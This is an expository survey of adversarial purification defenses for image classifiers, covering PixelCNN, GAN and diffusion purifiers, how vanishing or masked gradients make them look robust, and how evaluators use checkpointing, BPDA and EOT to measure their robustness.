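# Vanishing gradients through generative and diffusion-based input purification

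## How a purification defense works and how its robustness is measured

Adversarial purification protects an image classifier against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. A generative model, trained on examples to produce realistic images, first rewrites the input to remove the attacker's changes while preserving the content, and the classifier then labels the result. Researchers have built purifiers from several types of image generator since 2017, but their robustness is hard to establish because the strongest attacks rely on the gradient of the whole system, which can be difficult to compute. This gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A purifier may run a neural network tens, hundreds or thousands of times in a row, and the gradient through such a chain can be zero, infinite, wrong, or impossible to compute with the available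 memory. The attack then fails, which can make the system appear more robust than it is.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's rules

An adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to a correctly labelled image x but that the classifier labels wrongly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the standard illustration, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after the addition of a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

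Two bounds are commonly used to keep an attacked image close to the original. An ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") bound ε lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. The usual bound is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 bound ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to at most ε. The two bounds permit quite different attacks. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 bound of 0.5 that is common for this dataset. Shifting a single value by 0.4 stays within that ℓ2 bound but is more than ten times the usual ℓ∞ bound. A robustness figure measured under one bound is therefore weak evidence of robustness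 under the other.

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The bound covers the first part. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the allowed inputs as all valid images z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. For the second part, most work on purification assumes a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attacker who has full access to the classifier's architecture and weights and to the defense, and who knows the distribution of any randomness used at test time but not the values drawn. If the purifier adds random noise, the attacker can run a private copy of the defense as often as needed to study its average behaviour, but must submit the image before the defense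 draws the noise used in the evaluation.

### The purifier and its generative model

A purification defense places a purifier g in front of a classifier f, so the defended system is f(g(x)). The purifier should change an unaltered image little, so that g(x) ≈ x. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the purifier's training involves neither the classifier nor any particular attack, so an engineer can add it to an existing classifier without retraining either. Adversarial training, the main alternative, trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and most versions defend only against the kind of attack used in training.

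Purification is based on one explanation of why adversarial examples work, which Wiyatno and colleagues give in their review. According to this explanation, the perturbation pushes the input off the manifold of natural images, the thin region of pixel space that realistic pictures occupy, and the classifier has not been trained on inputs outside that region. A generative model has learned where the region lies and can move the image back into it, so the classifier receives the kind of input it was trained on.

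This is two claims, that perturbed images lie off the data distribution and that g returns them to a point where f gives the right label. Both can hold for every adversarial example made against f alone and still fail for examples made against the defended system. An attacker who knows g looks for an image x′ within the bound such that f mislabels g(x′), and the defense is robust only if no such image exists. How g behaves on images within the bound depends on the kind of generative model it uses.

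A PixelCNN treats an image as a sequence. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, order the pixels row by row from the top left and write the probability of the image as a product,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

in which each factor is the probability of one pixel given all the pixels above it and to its left. Within a pixel, the network predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both, and each prediction is a distribution over the 256 possible values. Masks on the network's filters keep information about later pixels out of the calculation. For a finished image the network computes all the factors in parallel, so the model assigns any picture an explicit probability at low cost. Generating is sequential, because each new pixel goes back into the network before it can predict the next. *Conditional Image Generation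 with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) calls this essential to image quality, since it lets each pixel depend on the earlier ones in complicated ways. A purifier that rewrites an image pixel by pixel inherits the long sequence.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no such probability to offer. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator G turns a vector z of random noise into an image G(z) in one pass, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from G. The discriminator learns to maximize, and the generator to minimize,

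E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image and E denotes the average. With unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and D outputs ½ everywhere. Real generators fall short of it, and they sometimes collapse many values of z onto the same picture. For purification the useful object is the range of G, the set of all images that it can produce. This set stands in for the manifold of natural images, and projecting onto it means finding the z whose image G(z) lies nearest to the input. The network gives no direct way of finding that z, so a purifier has to search.

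Diffusion models, the type in most recent purifiers, learn to undo noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical, a fixed process adds a little Gaussian noise to an image in each of 1,000 steps, until nothing of the image remains. Nobody has to run those steps one by one, because their sum has a closed form. In the notation that purifiers use, with time t running from 0 to 1 and t* the point where the noising stops,

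x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise and α, which depends on t*, falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at the end. A network learns to estimate n from the noisy image and the time. To generate, one starts from pure noise and walks back. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image x(t), and the update subtracts a small part of that estimate, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise:

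x(t−1) = [ x(t) − β / √(1 − α) · n̂ ] / √(1 − β) + σ · n′.

Here n̂ is the network's estimate, β is the amount of noise at this step, σ is a fixed scale, n′ is the fresh noise, and t is the step number. A purifier starts the reverse process from x(t*), the attacked image with noise added, so it runs only part of the chain.

The added noise is meant to hide the perturbation. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, stopping at t* = 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.90, so the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.32. On their pixel scale of −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063, a fifth of that standard deviation. The noise therefore hides the perturbation in any single value, but not across the whole image. A pattern that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by this amount has a length of about 3.3 after scaling by √α, while the noise has a standard deviation of only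 0.32 along any one direction. The noisy image still contains a trace of the attack, and whether it affects the label depends on how the denoising network treats it. A larger t* hides more of the trace but also more of the picture.

### Attacks and the figure they produce

The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L be the classification loss, a number that grows as the system's output moves away from the true label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update for an ℓ∞ bound, which for a defended system reads

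xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign ∇L( f(g(xₖ)), y ) ).

The gradient ∇L is with respect to the input pixels, η is the step size, and Π clips the result to the permitted range around the original image. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD usually starts at a random point within the bound, and the attacker may restart it many times.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much better points than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Their networks were ordinary classifiers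 with usable gradients, so the conjecture gives no assurance for a deep chain of purification steps.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ works as well as a gradient of 1 if its sign is right. PGD stalls when rounding turns the gradient into an exact zero, and it moves in arbitrary directions when rounding errors decide the sign. Croce and Hein found the first problem in a plain classifier with no purifier. A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues was so confident that the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, rounded to zero for almost every pixel. An improved PGD on that loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly labelled at ε = 0.031, compared with 81.30% under no attack. Other attacks on the same model reduced the figure to 40.22%.

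Results like these led Croce and Hein to build AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stops. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that does not change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled, which removes the rounding problem just described. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test, but it became the common standard.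 *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defenses, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known figure from any source.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly after the attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack can only lower it. It can't be interpreted without knowing the attack, the perturbation bound and the number of images. The number of images matters more for purifiers than for ordinary classifiers, because attacks on purifiers are slow and researchers often test on a small sample. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 2.2 points on 500.

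Randomness in the defense complicates both the attack and the measurement of robustness. When g draws fresh noise on each run, the gradient from one run applies only to that run, and a step based on it may not work on the next. Attackers address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximizes the average of the objective over the random transformations. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make objects designed to fool a classifier from any angle, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker runs the defense several times at the same point, averages the gradients and takes one step.

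Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per attack step for randomized defenses and report mean accuracy over five runs. They leave out the FAB attack because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation changes the classification. With 100 attack steps, 20 gradients per step and a purifier of 100 denoising steps, attacking one image takes 200,000 evaluations of the denoising network, each with a backward pass.

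AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defense, which makes results comparable but means the attacks are not tailored to any one defense. In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defense is fully specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but proving the claim requires showing that no attack within the threat model can succeed.

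### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A defense causes gradient masking if it lacks gradients that are useful for generating adversarial examples, although the examples exist. Some classifiers acquire the property in training. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose very design brings it about, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defense contains an operation without a derivative or is numerically unstable.
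- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defense is random.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next evaluation. Unrolled, the loop amounts to one extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit on the way back through it.

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study classifies its two generative purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, under vanishing and exploding gradients, one type of obfuscated gradients. The types can overlap. A diffusion purifier is random as well as deep, so an attacker needs EOT in addition to a usable gradient through the whole denoising chain. Of nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The study broke six of them completely and one partially, each under its own threat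 model.

They also list symptoms by which an evaluator can recognize masking. In each, an attacker with greater means does no better than one with less:

1. A one-step attack outperforms an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks, which use only the system's outputs, outperform white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker could run every one of them.
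3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the change, the attacker can swap a photograph of a cat for one of a truck, which no purifier should turn back into a cat, so any surviving accuracy is a fault of the attack.
4. Random sampling within the bound, with 100,000 or more tries, turns up adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
5. A larger bound does not bring more success.

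Croce and Hein's tables show the second symptom in a CIFAR-10 defense by Xiao and colleagues. Cross-entropy PGD left a robust accuracy of 39.99% at ε = 0.031, and FAB, which also depends on gradients, did not reduce accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The defense's own paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these behaviours may not characterize every case of masking, and they could miss many cases involving purifiers. All five symptoms indicate a nearly useless gradient. If the gradient is only partly wrong, PGD can still outperform a single-step attack and random search, and reach 100% success once the bound is large enough, yet succeed much less often at 8/255 than it would with the correct gradient.

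## Why gradients fail in a long chain of purification steps

In a purification defense, the gradient that PGD needs has to pass back through the purifier. Most generative purifiers repeat one operation many times, so the purifier can be written as N steps in a row. Let s₀ be the input image and sₖ the image after step k:

s₀ = x,  sₖ = gₖ(sₖ₋₁),  g(x) = s_N.

In a diffusion purifier, g₁ adds the noise and every later step removes a little of it.

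### The gradient as a product

The Jacobian Jₖ of step k is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output value i per unit change in input value j. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Nᵀ · v,

where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image s_N, and ᵀ marks the transposed matrix. Backpropagation works through this product from right to left. It starts with v, multiplies by the Jacobian of the last purification step, then by that of the step before, until it reaches the input. For a CIFAR-10 image each Jacobian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, but the software never writes one out. It computes only the product of the matrix with the current gradient, at a cost similar to that of running the step.

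Each multiplication lengthens or shortens the gradient by some factor, the gain of that step. Gains compound, so a small departure from 1 matters over a long chain:

| Average gain per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1.1 | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and the largest is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over 1,000 steps, a gain of 0.9 per step gives exactly zero and a gain of 1.1 gives infinity, while over 100 steps both give usable numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, which engineers often use to save memory, the range is narrower, and the same gains reach zero after about 165 steps and infinity after about 117. If a very confident classifier supplies a v of size 10⁻²⁰, a gain of 0.9 reaches zero in 32-bit arithmetic after about 550 steps instead of 990.

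Because ℓ∞ PGD uses only signs, the small values in the table do no harm until they round to zero. Infinities are worse than zeros, because two of opposite sign add up to an undefined value that spoils the whole image. An attacker can avoid both by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length after each Jacobian, since a positive factor common to all pixels changes no sign. (With EOT the factor has to be the same for every run in the average, or some runs will count for more than others.)

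Rescaling does not help when the gains differ between directions. After 100 steps, a component with a gain of 1.1 is 5 × 10⁸ times as large as one with a gain of 0.9, and a 32-bit floating-point number is precise to only about one part in 17 million. For most pixels, the large component determines the sign of the gradient, as it should. But where the large component's contributions to a pixel nearly cancel, the remainder is mostly rounding error, and the attack moves that pixel in an arbitrary direction.

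How large are the gains in a real purifier? For a diffusion model, the denoising update in the previous section gives the Jacobian of one step directly:

J = [ I − β / √(1 − α) · D ] / √(1 − β),

where I is the identity matrix and D is the Jacobian of the network's noise estimate. The fresh noise σ · n′ does not appear, because it is a constant added at the end. Since β is small, each step is close to the identity, and so the gain is usually close to 1 however many layers the network has.

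In an idealized case, natural images fill a flat surface in pixel space and the network estimates the noise perfectly. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and t* = 0.1, or 100 denoising steps, each step multiplies the gradient along the surface by about 1.001, and over the whole chain these gains exactly undo the shrinkage from the noising step. At right angles to the surface, the factor is 0.98 at the noisiest step and falls below one half near the end. The first 99 steps shrink that part of the gradient about a thousandfold, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily, and the last step reduces it to zero. This is the true gradient rather than a numerical error, because the purifier erases any change off the surface. An attacker therefore gains nothing by perturbing the image in those directions.

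Kang, Song and Li (2023) conclude in *DiffAttack* that gradients could vanish or explode in real networks, because hundreds of denoising iterations, each through a network tens of layers deep, create a graph of thousands of layers. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, backpropagated through all 100 denoising steps of DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, and their attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 90.49% to 45.83%. A vanished gradient could not have caused this drop, although a better gradient might cause a larger one.

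### Four failures under one name

Gradient attacks on purifiers can fail in at least four ways that need different fixes, but discussions often call all of them "vanishing gradients".

**The gradient is zero or infinite.** This is the numerical failure in the table above, and it can also occur without a long chain. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense by Dhillon and colleagues that randomly switches off neurons, divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues corrected the instability, averaged gradients over ten runs, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. A zero or infinite gradient is at least easy to notice by printing it.

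**The gradient is correct but points in a useless direction.** A derivative describes the loss only very near the current image. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in a detector of adversarial examples that measures an input's distances to its nearest neighbours in a set of clean images. The distances are differentiable, but the gradient is computed for the current neighbours, which change as the image moves, so gradient descent failed to optimize the detector's score. Randomness can have a similar effect in a diffusion purifier if EOT averages too few runs, and an evaluator can check for this by averaging more. Li and colleagues used 20 runs per gradient and 200 attack steps. Doubling the runs gave 45.64% robust accuracy and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both within the spread of about 1.3 points between repetitions.

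**The gradient is wrong.** Here the software returns a vector that is not the derivative of the system the defender runs, because of an approximation or a programming error. This failure is the hardest to spot, since the numbers are finite and of ordinary size and the attack makes some progress. A finite-difference test can expose it. The evaluator fixes all random draws, picks a direction u and a small h, and compares u · ∇L with

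[ L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u) ] / 2h,

where L(x) is the loss of the whole defended system on input x. The two should agree, provided that h is large enough for the difference to exceed rounding error. A correct gradient that happens to be useless for the attack passes this test, and a wrong one fails.

**The gradient does not fit in memory.** The program stops before computing the gradient, and the evaluator has to use a substitute that may be wrong or useless. Many of the disputed results on diffusion purifiers began with this problem. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the doubtful reliability of earlier evaluations partly to studies that approximated the gradient to save memory, or bypassed the diffusion process in the backward pass.

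### The memory bill and checkpointing

Backpropagation needs memory because the derivative of a nonlinear layer depends on the values that entered it. During the forward pass, the software stores these values, called activations, for every layer of every step until the backward pass has used them. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), which studies gradients through diffusion models outside the purification setting, traces the memory cost to the product of Jacobians, since each factor needs its own stored activations. Nie and colleagues likewise note that, for DiffPure, memory grows in proportion to the number of network evaluations.

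If each step stores 1 GB of activations, a purifier with 100 steps needs 100 GB for a single gradient, and running EOT with several runs in parallel multiplies that. For larger images, 1 GB per step is a low estimate. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports up to 25 GB for five denoising steps of a diffusion model at 256 × 256 pixels, or up to 5 GB per step. At that rate, 100 steps would need 500 GB.

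Almost all of this is activations. The images that pass from one step to the next are tiny by comparison. At four bytes per value, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 KB, so 100 of them take 1.2 MB. Even at 256 × 256 pixels, a thousand stored images take less than 1 GB. Checkpointing uses this difference, and for a purifier it works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forward without keeping activations, and store only the images s₀, s₁, …, s_N.
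2. Run the classifier on s_N and compute v, the gradient of the loss with respect to s_N.
3. Take the stored image s_{N−1} and run the last step again, this time keeping its activations. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of that step, then discard the activations.
4. Do the same for the step before, and continue until the gradient reaches s₀.

Memory holds the activations of only one step at a time, 1 GB in the example, so the total grows with N only through the stored images. This gives the exact full gradient.

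Rebuilding activations instead of storing them requires a second forward pass through each step, so 100 denoising steps take 200 forward and 100 backward evaluations of the network. If a backward evaluation takes about as long as a forward one, computing the gradient takes about 50% longer than it would with unlimited memory. This is a modest increase in an already large amount of computation. Li and colleagues count 400,000 network calls per image for their attack, excluding recomputation.

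Before this method was used to attack purifiers, *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) used it to train a faster image generator, keeping the partly denoised images and recomputing the network calls. Kang and colleagues describe themselves as the first to attack diffusion purifiers this way. They measured memory use on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 images on a single graphics card. An earlier attack that kept all activations needed memory in proportion to the number of steps and could not reach 30 steps. Kang and colleagues' attack used an almost constant amount of memory up to 1,000 steps, with a comparable running time.

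Before checkpointing became common, evaluators got around the memory limit in other ways. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), took gradients from a surrogate process with fewer, larger denoising steps.

Checkpointing gives the correct gradient only if the second run of each step exactly repeats the first, and a diffusion purifier is random. Suppose an attacker stores every tenth image and rebuilds the steps between them ten at a time. If the rebuilt steps draw new noise, each step after the first starts from a different image than it did in the original run, and the difference grows with each step. The resulting product combines Jacobians from two runs and is not the gradient of either. The attacker therefore has to replay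 the same noise, either by saving the state of the random number generator before each step or by storing the noise itself, which takes another 12 KB per step.

When the image at every step is stored, the gradient of a plain diffusion purifier is less sensitive to changes in the noise. Each rebuilt step starts from the correct image, and the update adds the new noise after the network call, so the noise doesn't affect the Jacobian. Accordingly, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that failing to preserve the noise makes little difference for these purifiers. It does matter for guided purifiers, which steer each denoising step towards a noisy copy of the input, because the noise then enters the derivative. The time value passed to the network must also match, and Kassis and colleagues found mismatched time values, among other errors, in published checkpointing code.

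### Replacing the purifier on the backward pass

BPDA, short for backward pass differentiable approximation, does without the chain of Jacobians. Athalye and colleagues developed it for defenses with shattered gradients, but they note that it also applies to differentiable networks whose gradients are unhelpful. One attack step goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image x and keep only the output g(x).
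2. Run the classifier on g(x) and compute v, the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x).
3. Choose a function h that resembles g and is easy to differentiate. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of h in place of the product J₁ᵀ · … · J_Nᵀ.
4. Use the result as the gradient in the PGD update, and start again from the new image.

For a random purifier the attacker combines this with EOT.

The simplest choice of h is the identity, h(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the third step leaves v as it is:

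∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ v.

In BPDA, the attacker takes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. Only the classifier's activations need to be stored, so memory use does not grow with the length of the purification chain. The gradient is inexact at every step, and BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with the true gradient.

The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation h in both the forward and backward passes was either many times less effective or completely ineffective, depending on the defense. This makes sense because the attack would then target the approximation instead of the real defense.

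BPDA succeeded against several defenses from 2018 that had seemed robust. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits that record which of a series of thresholds it exceeds. The derivative of this step function is zero almost everywhere, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp on the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, accuracy was 50% under the attack built by the defense's designers and 0% under BPDA. For JPEG compression and for rounding pixels to fewer levels, using the identity function on the backward pass was good enough.

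The identity version of BPDA assumes that g(x) ≈ x, which every purifier aims for. This condition concerns the values of g, but an attack depends on how g responds to changes in its input. For example, rounding each pixel value to one of 64 levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The levels are about 4/255 apart, however, so a change of 8/255 moves the output by about two levels, and the identity approximates this well. A perfect purifier that maps every image within 8/255 of x back to x is also close to the identity, because it never alters a pixel value by more than 8/255, but its output does not respond to the perturbation at all. BPDA therefore requires the purifier to pass the perturbation on, so that g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ δ for the perturbations δ that the attack tries.

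A diffusion purifier tends to violate this. In the idealized case above, the product of Jacobians keeps the part of the gradient along the surface of natural images and removes the rest. BPDA with the identity keeps the whole gradient, so the attack uses much of the permitted perturbation on changes that the purifier removes.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how different purifiers alter clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity. Diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason that BPDA works poorly on them. Their attack results mostly fit this explanation. On 500 images with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, BPDA with the identity and EOT caused misclassification of 77.6% of images behind a mean filter and 81.8% behind a Gaussian filter, but only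 15.8% behind DiffPure. An attack that instead backpropagated through a short diffusion purifier succeeded on 63.6% of images behind DiffPure.

Two details weaken the inference. First, these are transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues built each adversarial image against a substitute purifier with three denoising steps and then tested it on the others, so the low figure for DiffPure reflects the mismatch between DiffPure and the substitute as well as the poor gradient. Second, BPDA reached 64.0% on SSNI, a diffusion purifier that adjusts the amount of noise to each image, compared with 54.2% on JPEG compression. Evidently, either diffusion purifiers differ a good deal in their distance from the identity, or that distance is not the only thing that matters.

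Li and colleagues compared attacks on DiffPure directly, without transfer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BPDA left a robust accuracy of 81.40%, about nine points below the accuracy without an attack. An attack using the full gradient, computed by checkpointing, left 45.83%. An evaluator who ran only BPDA would have measured nearly twice the robust accuracy that remained under the stronger attack, and would have seen no sign of a vanishing gradient.

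## PixelDefend, a PixelCNN purifier (2017)

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a PixelCNN both to detect adversarial images and to clean them. An attack through the whole purifier achieved nothing, but BPDA later broke the defense. By contrast, an attack with the full gradient did far more damage than BPDA on DiffPure, a purifier published five years later.

### Adversarial images as improbable images

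PixelDefend is based on a version of the idea that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images. Song and colleagues proposed that most adversarial images fall in regions where the training distribution has low probability. This can be tested with a PixelCNN, which computes a probability for any image.

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then altered test images by up to 8/255 in five ways, four of them attacks on a ResNet (a common type of deep image classifier) with 92% accuracy, and the fifth plain random noise. They measured probability in bits per dimension,

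BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072,

so a higher value means a less probable image. Clean test images average about 3.0. Since the measure is an average over 3,072 colour values, a rise of only 0.1 means that the image is about 10⁹² times less probable. All five kinds of change lowered the likelihood systematically, although the PixelCNN's training had involved neither the attacks nor the ResNet.

To turn this into a test for a single image, they ranked its probability among those of N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable than the input, then

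p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

is the p-value for the claim that the input comes from the training distribution. Clean test images gave p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. The p-values of altered images departed clearly from an even spread, most of all for random noise and the two attacks that make the largest changes.

The result for random noise fits the hypothesis poorly. Adding noise raised the number of test images above 4.5 bits per dimension from 175 to 9,874 out of 10,000, yet the ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. So low probability alone does not fool this classifier. Song and colleagues reply that resistance to noise is a property of particular networks and does not follow from the data. They describe a classifier that copies the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above it, which would score about 90.6% on clean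 images and 11.0% on noisy ones. This example shows that a classifier can be accurate on clean images and still fail on improbable ones, but not that real classifiers fail on adversarial images because those images are improbable.

### The greedy purifier

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image that differs from the input by at most 16 in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker is expected to change each value by at most 8, so the search range includes the original image. An exact search is infeasible, and gradient-based search did badly when Song and colleagues tried it. They ran L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer for problems with bounds, on ten attacked images with 100 random starting points each, and most runs ended with an image less probable than the attacked one.

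They therefore adopted a greedy procedure that goes through the colour values in the PixelCNN's own order, row by row:

1. Take the next colour value x and set its permitted range from x − 16 to x + 16, cut off at 0 and 255.
2. Run the PixelCNN on the partly purified image to get a probability for each of the 256 possible values at this position, given the values already reset.
3. Replace x with the most probable value in the range, and move on.

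After 3,072 replacements, the image goes to the classifier. The procedure never revises an earlier choice, so it may not find the most probable image in the range, and the purified images remained less probable than clean ones. Caching to avoid repeated calculations brought the speed to 3.6 images per second on one graphics card.

If the range were too wide, every input would turn into the same highly probable picture, and even a range of 16 harms clean images. Song and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that leaves an image unchanged if it is probable enough, with a threshold of 3.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. They chose the threshold using attacked validation images, and concede that this version is no longer independent of the attack.

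### The claimed robustness

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the strongest of the attacks that Song and colleagues tried.

| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, PixelDefend | Attacked, PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 92% | 0% | 85% | 46% |
| Ordinary VGG (an older network design) | 89% | 0% | 82% | 61% |
| ResNet with adversarial training on one-step attacks | 91% | 0% | 88% | 69% |

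The adaptive version raises accuracy in the last row to 90% on clean images and 70% under attack. Without a purifier, the best accuracy under attack was 32%, from a ResNet trained on multi-step attacks.

Two features of the evaluation favour the defense. "Strongest attack" means the single attack that gave the lowest accuracy, whereas an attacker could pick the best one for each image. More importantly, Song and colleagues computed the attacks against the classifier alone, then passed the images through PixelDefend. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest change that fools the bare classifier. With PixelDefend in front of an ordinary ResNet, accuracy was 80% under DeepFool and 78% under Carlini-Wagner, whether the bound was 2, 8 or 16. A purifier can easily erase a tiny change aimed at the classifier, so these figures are little evidence of how the defense handles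 changes aimed at both the classifier and the purifier.

### Three reasons to expect an end-to-end attack to fail

Song and colleagues did consider an attack on the combined system, and gave three reasons for thinking that it would rarely succeed:

- **The attack they tried failed.** They unrolled the purification into one differentiable network and attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), a version of PGD that starts from the original image. The network was so deep that its gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about 10 hours to process 100 images on one graphics card.
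- **The likelihood resists gradient descent.** Their evidence is the L-BFGS-B experiment.
- **The two models are separate.** The PixelCNN and the classifier have independent parameters, so a change that makes an image more probable has little correlation with a change that makes the classifier wrong. An image that does both should therefore be hard to find.

The failed attack is weaker evidence than it looks. Like PGD, BIM uses only the gradient's sign, so each step moves a colour value by 1/255 unless its gradient is zero. Unchanged images therefore suggest that the gradient was exactly zero almost everywhere. Depth can cause this, because a gradient multiplied by an average factor below about 0.967 at each of 3,072 steps underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

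The greedy algorithm also produces zero gradients for a reason unrelated to depth. An input value x affects the purified image only by setting the limits of its own range, because the PixelCNN's prediction for that position depends on the values already reset. If the most probable value lies inside the range, a very small change in x alters nothing, and the derivative is exactly zero. A change of 8 levels, however, shifts the whole range by 8, which may bring a more probable value into the range or exclude the current choice, and every later prediction then depends on the new choice. An attacker may therefore be able to steer the purifier even where its gradients are zero.

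The 10 hours work out to six minutes per image for one unsuccessful method, which is at most an argument that attacks need a lot of computing time. A BPDA step needs only one purification, and at 3.6 images per second, 1,000 purifications take less than five minutes.

The likelihood seems hard to optimize because of how the PixelCNN represents its predictions. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) repeated the optimization with a model that outputs a smooth curve over pixel values instead of 256 separate probabilities, and this time gradient descent raised the likelihood.

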